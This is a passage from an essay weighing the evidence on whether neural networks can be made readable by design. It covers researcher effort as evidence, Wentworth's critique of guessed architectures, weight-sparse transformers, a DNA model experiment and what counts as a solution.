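### Did informed people stay away for a reason?

The formula takes the size of the search as given, but researchers choose what to work on. If many of them considered interpretability by design and decided it wouldn't work, their choice not to pursue it is evidence against a good method existing.

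Suppose we would see this little effort 80% of the time if the route were hopeless, but only 50% of the time if it were promising. That would multiply the odds that a method exists by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A probability of 0.47 (odds of about 0.9 to 1) would fall to about 0.36 (odds of about 0.56 to 1). In this example, the small number of people searching is stronger evidence against a method than their failure to find one.

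The real effect is probably smaller. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid readable networks, and universities have reasons connected with publishing and training. Most of these reasons would apply even if a good method existed. Researchers also copy each other's choice of topic, so far fewer people have independently judged the alternative than work on post-hoc methods. If low effort is nearly as likely when a good method exists as when none does, it hardly changes the odds that one exists.

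Some informed people at Anthropic did make a judgement, though. They tried to remove superposition from the company's models and stopped because the results were discouraging. That deserves weight, but their attempt was part of the search and is already included in d, so treating it as a reason for low effort as well would count it twice.

The detailed critic in the 2020 discussion is a less clear case. He doubted that developers would ever understand a dangerous system well enough to decide against releasing it, and he thought several other ways of preventing a catastrophe were more plausible. Yet he called the general research direction good and wanted more people to work on it. He was pessimistic about the final goal, but that wouldn't justify having almost no one work in the field.

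Experts can also be wrong about which methods will work. After the paper on weight-sparse transformers came out in 2025, another interpretability researcher said in an online discussion that they hadn't tried the idea because it didn't fit their picture of how networks compute. They hadn't finished reading the paper, but they said the results looked possibly better than they had predicted earlier that year. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests the researcher may have been too pessimistic about a method they had avoided.

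### Can anyone guess the right architecture?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that this kind of search is misdirected. He thinks the world has a preferred way of dividing into concepts, which he calls its ontology, and that networks trained on the world divide in a similar way, so someone who picks an architecture to make a network readable is guessing at those divisions. He compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or at any existing map. The map will be wrong, and adjusting it without looking won't fix it.

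His first example is the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Small trees are easy to read, and in the 2000s researchers combined many of them into larger models called random forests. People could often find some readable structure in a forest, but they couldn't see at a glance what its parts represented, and forests performed unimpressively by today's standards.

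Sparsity is a better guess, and Wentworth agrees that the world contains a lot of it. But anyone who trains for it has to choose a specific penalty. A common one is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, which is convenient to minimise. Wentworth says we can't infer from a general belief in sparsity that this is the right penalty, or that the activations of a particular architecture are the right things to make sparse. He wants evidence for each such detail.

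Wentworth expects researchers who start with a rough guess to get too little feedback to improve it. If the guess is wrong, the inside of the network will look like a mess, and they will learn only that the guess was wrong.

The disagreement is largely about whether a partly correct guess produces a visible improvement. Suppose a design involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices. If each correct choice makes the network slightly more readable, researchers can test the choices one at a time and finish in about 20 experiments. If the network becomes readable only when all 20 are right, they may have to search through 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

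A researcher who worked on the weight-sparse transformers replied that partly correct guesses do help. He conceded that nobody can identify the right concepts from sparsity alone, and that too much sparsity eventually does harm. But he argued that sparse autoencoders rely on little more than the guess that concepts are rarely active, and their features still seem closer to real concepts than individual neurons do. If partly correct guesses were useless, the autoencoders might have produced only random sparse patterns. The weight-sparse models add a second guess, that concepts also interact sparsely, and behaviours that used to require a huge tangle of features now have simple circuits. He proposed adding such constraints slowly and checking each time whether the model becomes easier to understand.

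This is a good answer to the claim that guessing can't produce any progress. It is less effective against the weaker claim that guessing stops producing progress long before the network is understood. Two improvements in a row don't show that a third will follow, and nobody has shown that the circuits stay readable in large models.

A synthetic biologist who spent a few months making a DNA language model more readable reported mixed evidence that a good method exists. Many neurons matched recognisable concepts, and the model still trained well with the changes. But the biologist could never have guessed those concepts beforehand. For two 22-letter DNA patterns, CRP and FNR, they had hoped to find one neuron per pattern but instead found groups of neurons, with each neuron active at a single position within the pattern. The most useful tool was a picture of how similar the model's activations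 were at different positions, which doesn't assume that each concept has its own neuron.

Performance could also provide feedback, since a constraint that matches the real structure of the data should help a network learn, and one that conflicts with it should hurt. When the same biologist built in the fact that DNA can be read from either strand, the model trained far more quickly. Weight sparsity is at best partly right by this test, because sparse models take far more computing power to train, although part of the difference comes from the design of graphics chips and isn't evidence about whether sparsity fits the data. Faster training doesn't guarantee readability. The biologist's unconstrained models learned many features that treated the two strands alike, but no such features seemed to appear in the constrained models.

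### If effort grew tenfold

Wentworth and the weight-sparse researcher would presumably expect different results from ten times as much work. If Wentworth is right, most of the extra projects would produce new architectures with small improvements that don't combine, and readable models would stay small or expensive. The money would be better spent on finding out how trained networks and the world divide into concepts. This post-hoc research would be a necessary first step towards interpretability by design.

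If the weight-sparse researcher is right, progress should be steadier. Each useful constraint should make circuits smaller in models of the same ability, and later teams should be able to build on it. The largest readable model should grow well beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the extra computing power needed should fall.

They would also draw different conclusions from further failure. Suppose d is 0.1 today. If the additional projects are as well aimed as the existing ones and independent of them, ten times the total effort would raise d to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that a good method exists from a prior of 0.5 to about 0.26. But if nearly all the projects depend on the same bad guess, d might rise only to 0.12, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to about 0.47. Someone who accepts Wentworth's argument should therefore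 be less discouraged by a long series of failed architectures, because those failures were likely whether or not a good method exists.

### Is "none found" still true?

In 2020, Filan could fairly say that the problem had no solution. Whether that is still true in 2026 depends on how much a method must achieve to count as a solution.

A method meets a modest standard if it produces a network whose answers visibly depend on parts that people can name, with only a small loss of accuracy. Researchers have arguably met this standard for small image classifiers, as long as they check that the parts match their labels. Steerling-8B comes closest among large language models, but part of its computation bypasses the named parts, and most of the evidence for its readability comes from the company that built it.

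A different standard is whether people can trace how the model works, even if it takes a lot of compute. The weight-sparse transformers meet this standard for a few simple behaviours. Nobody has built a fully readable model of GPT-3's ability, but one of the transformers' developers thinks it would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, even if the same method couldn't produce a better one.

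Filan's own standard is much higher. The method should work during training, add little overhead, and let developers judge before release whether a system could and would cause a catastrophe. But he doesn't require any one person to understand every neuron. The first commenter said that probably nobody understands how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates. Filan replied that the company's engineers understand its intermediate parts and how they fit together, and that this shared understanding would be enough.

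No existing method comes near that, so "none found" is still accurate by Filan's standard. It's less useful for describing progress, because a method can fall short by a little or a lot. Filan imagined tools that would classify a system as "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and said the question was how often they would return "don't know". That rate would be a better measure than whether a method exists, but nobody can calculate it yet for existing readable language models.

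Partial success also affects the probability that a full method exists. If results like the weight-sparse circuits were twice as likely if a full method exists as if none does, they would double the odds. After a poor search with d = 0.1, the odds would rise from 0.9 to 1.8, a probability of about 0.64, up from the 0.5 we started with. The factor of two is a guess, and it would be close to one if we expected simple circuits to appear in small models whether or not a full method exists.
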